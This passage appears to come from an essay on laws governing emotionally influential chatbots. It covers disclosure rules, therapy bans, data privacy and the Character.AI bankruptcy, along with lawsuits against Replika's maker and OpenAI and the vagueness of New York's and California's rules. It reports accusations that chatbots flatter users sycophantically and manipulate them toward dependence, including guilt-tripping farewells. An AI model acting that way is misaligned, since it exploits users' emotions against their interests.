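Their first proposal was that people must know when someone uses an affective device on them. A shop would have to put up a sign, and a software company would have to disclose that its product included a program like Klein's CASPER. Customers could then refuse, or switch the program off. The EU now requires such a notice for biometric emotion recognition. Chatbot laws require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, but not that the machine may try to change how they feel. No chatbot law gives adults a way to turn off emotional influence and keep using the chatbot.

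Steen and Kim also wanted to stop companies from selling CASPER-like programs as a substitute for professional treatment of conditions such as depression and schizophrenia. Some states have since adopted versions of this restriction. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and Nevada has restricted claims that an AI system can provide mental health care. Under these laws, a general chatbot that never claims to be a therapist can still discuss someone's depression for hours.

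Their remaining proposal was to protect data from affective devices under HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. Congress has not done this. HIPAA covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it generally does not apply to what people tell a companion app. In 2025, Utah adopted a small part of the idea by restricting the sale of personal information from mental health chatbots.

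The bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, shows why this gap matters. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that the company holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles, which a buyer might acquire. An ethical contract would have the same problem, since users may have trusted the original company but know nothing about the buyer.

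### Enforcement so far

The most prominent cases have relied on older, more general laws rather than rules about emotion. In 2025 the Italian data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika under European privacy law. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had not checked their ages.

Eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October 2026. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. Cowie similarly demanded that builders be honest about their systems' limitations, but a court can now impose penalties if they are not. The states also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

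That second accusation may be harder to prove. Training on approval can make a model sycophantic by accident, so sycophancy alone is weak evidence of a plan. A false statement about safety can be unlawful regardless of what caused the underlying fault.

Regulators have also questioned companies without suing them. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' harmful effects on children. Such inquiries can reveal what companies knew, but they don't require new safeguards.

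Voluntary changes are easy to reverse. Character.AI restricted minors' access to some of its features, and the 40 attorneys general objected that a future owner could lift the restrictions. OpenAI could likewise drop its break reminders wherever the law does not require them.

### Why some proposals lapsed

Companies had little reason to adopt the early safeguards on their own. Reynolds and Picard's contract made people feel that the system respected their privacy somewhat more, but it did not make them significantly more willing to use it. Steen and Kim's panel thought it fair for a salesman to admit to reading their emotions, but said they would shop elsewhere. Both studies were small and hypothetical, but they suggest that a company that was honest about reading emotions might gain nothing and lose customers to one that kept quiet.

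Some proposals also became harder to carry out as the technology changed. Designers chose which emotions a sensor recognised, so an ethical contract could list them. A language model can respond to almost any feeling a user describes, and its developers cannot list in advance everything it might infer. They could still state who can read the conversations and what the company uses them for, so the change in technology does not explain why companies neglected those parts of the contract.

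Another objection is that rules about emotion are too vague to work. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of New York's categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Article 48 bans flattery and sycophancy without defining either. Researchers measure sycophancy in several ways, and a model can do well on one test and badly on another, so a company may not know whether it has complied.

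A chatbot might also become less safe if its company follows the rules too cautiously. The law bans unprompted questions about emotions, so a company worried about penalties of $25,000 might train its chatbot not to ask how a teenager is feeling, even when the teenager hints at despair and a good friend would ask.

The vagueness objection has limits. Consumer law has long banned "deceptive" practices without listing them all, and courts have decided case by case what the word covers. Article 48 also lets the attorney general issue detailed regulations. But companies had only about two months between its signing and its effective date, which LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes as a short turnaround.

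Opponents of strict rules have also argued that such rules would block useful products, and one bill has already failed for this reason. In October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No developer can promise that a language model will never do this. Newsom wrote that such broad restrictions might unintentionally amount to a total ban on minors using these products.

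His objection was reasonable, since a rule that no product can meet is in practice a ban. But he was objecting to a standard of near-perfect safety, and many of the early proposals were much less strict. A chatbot is no less useful if its company publishes what it does with users' confidences or lets them leave without a guilt trip. The well-being app Flourish never used manipulative farewells in De Freitas's audit, so at least the second safeguard is practicable.

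California and New York have now chosen different methods. California's newest law makes developers examine the risks and submit to audits, as Klein and Cowie would have wanted. The same set of bills limits chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). New York has banned particular behaviours. Gluck thinks other states could copy either model when their legislatures meet in 2027. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Companies may also find it cheaper to shut minors out than to build a chatbot that never flatters them.
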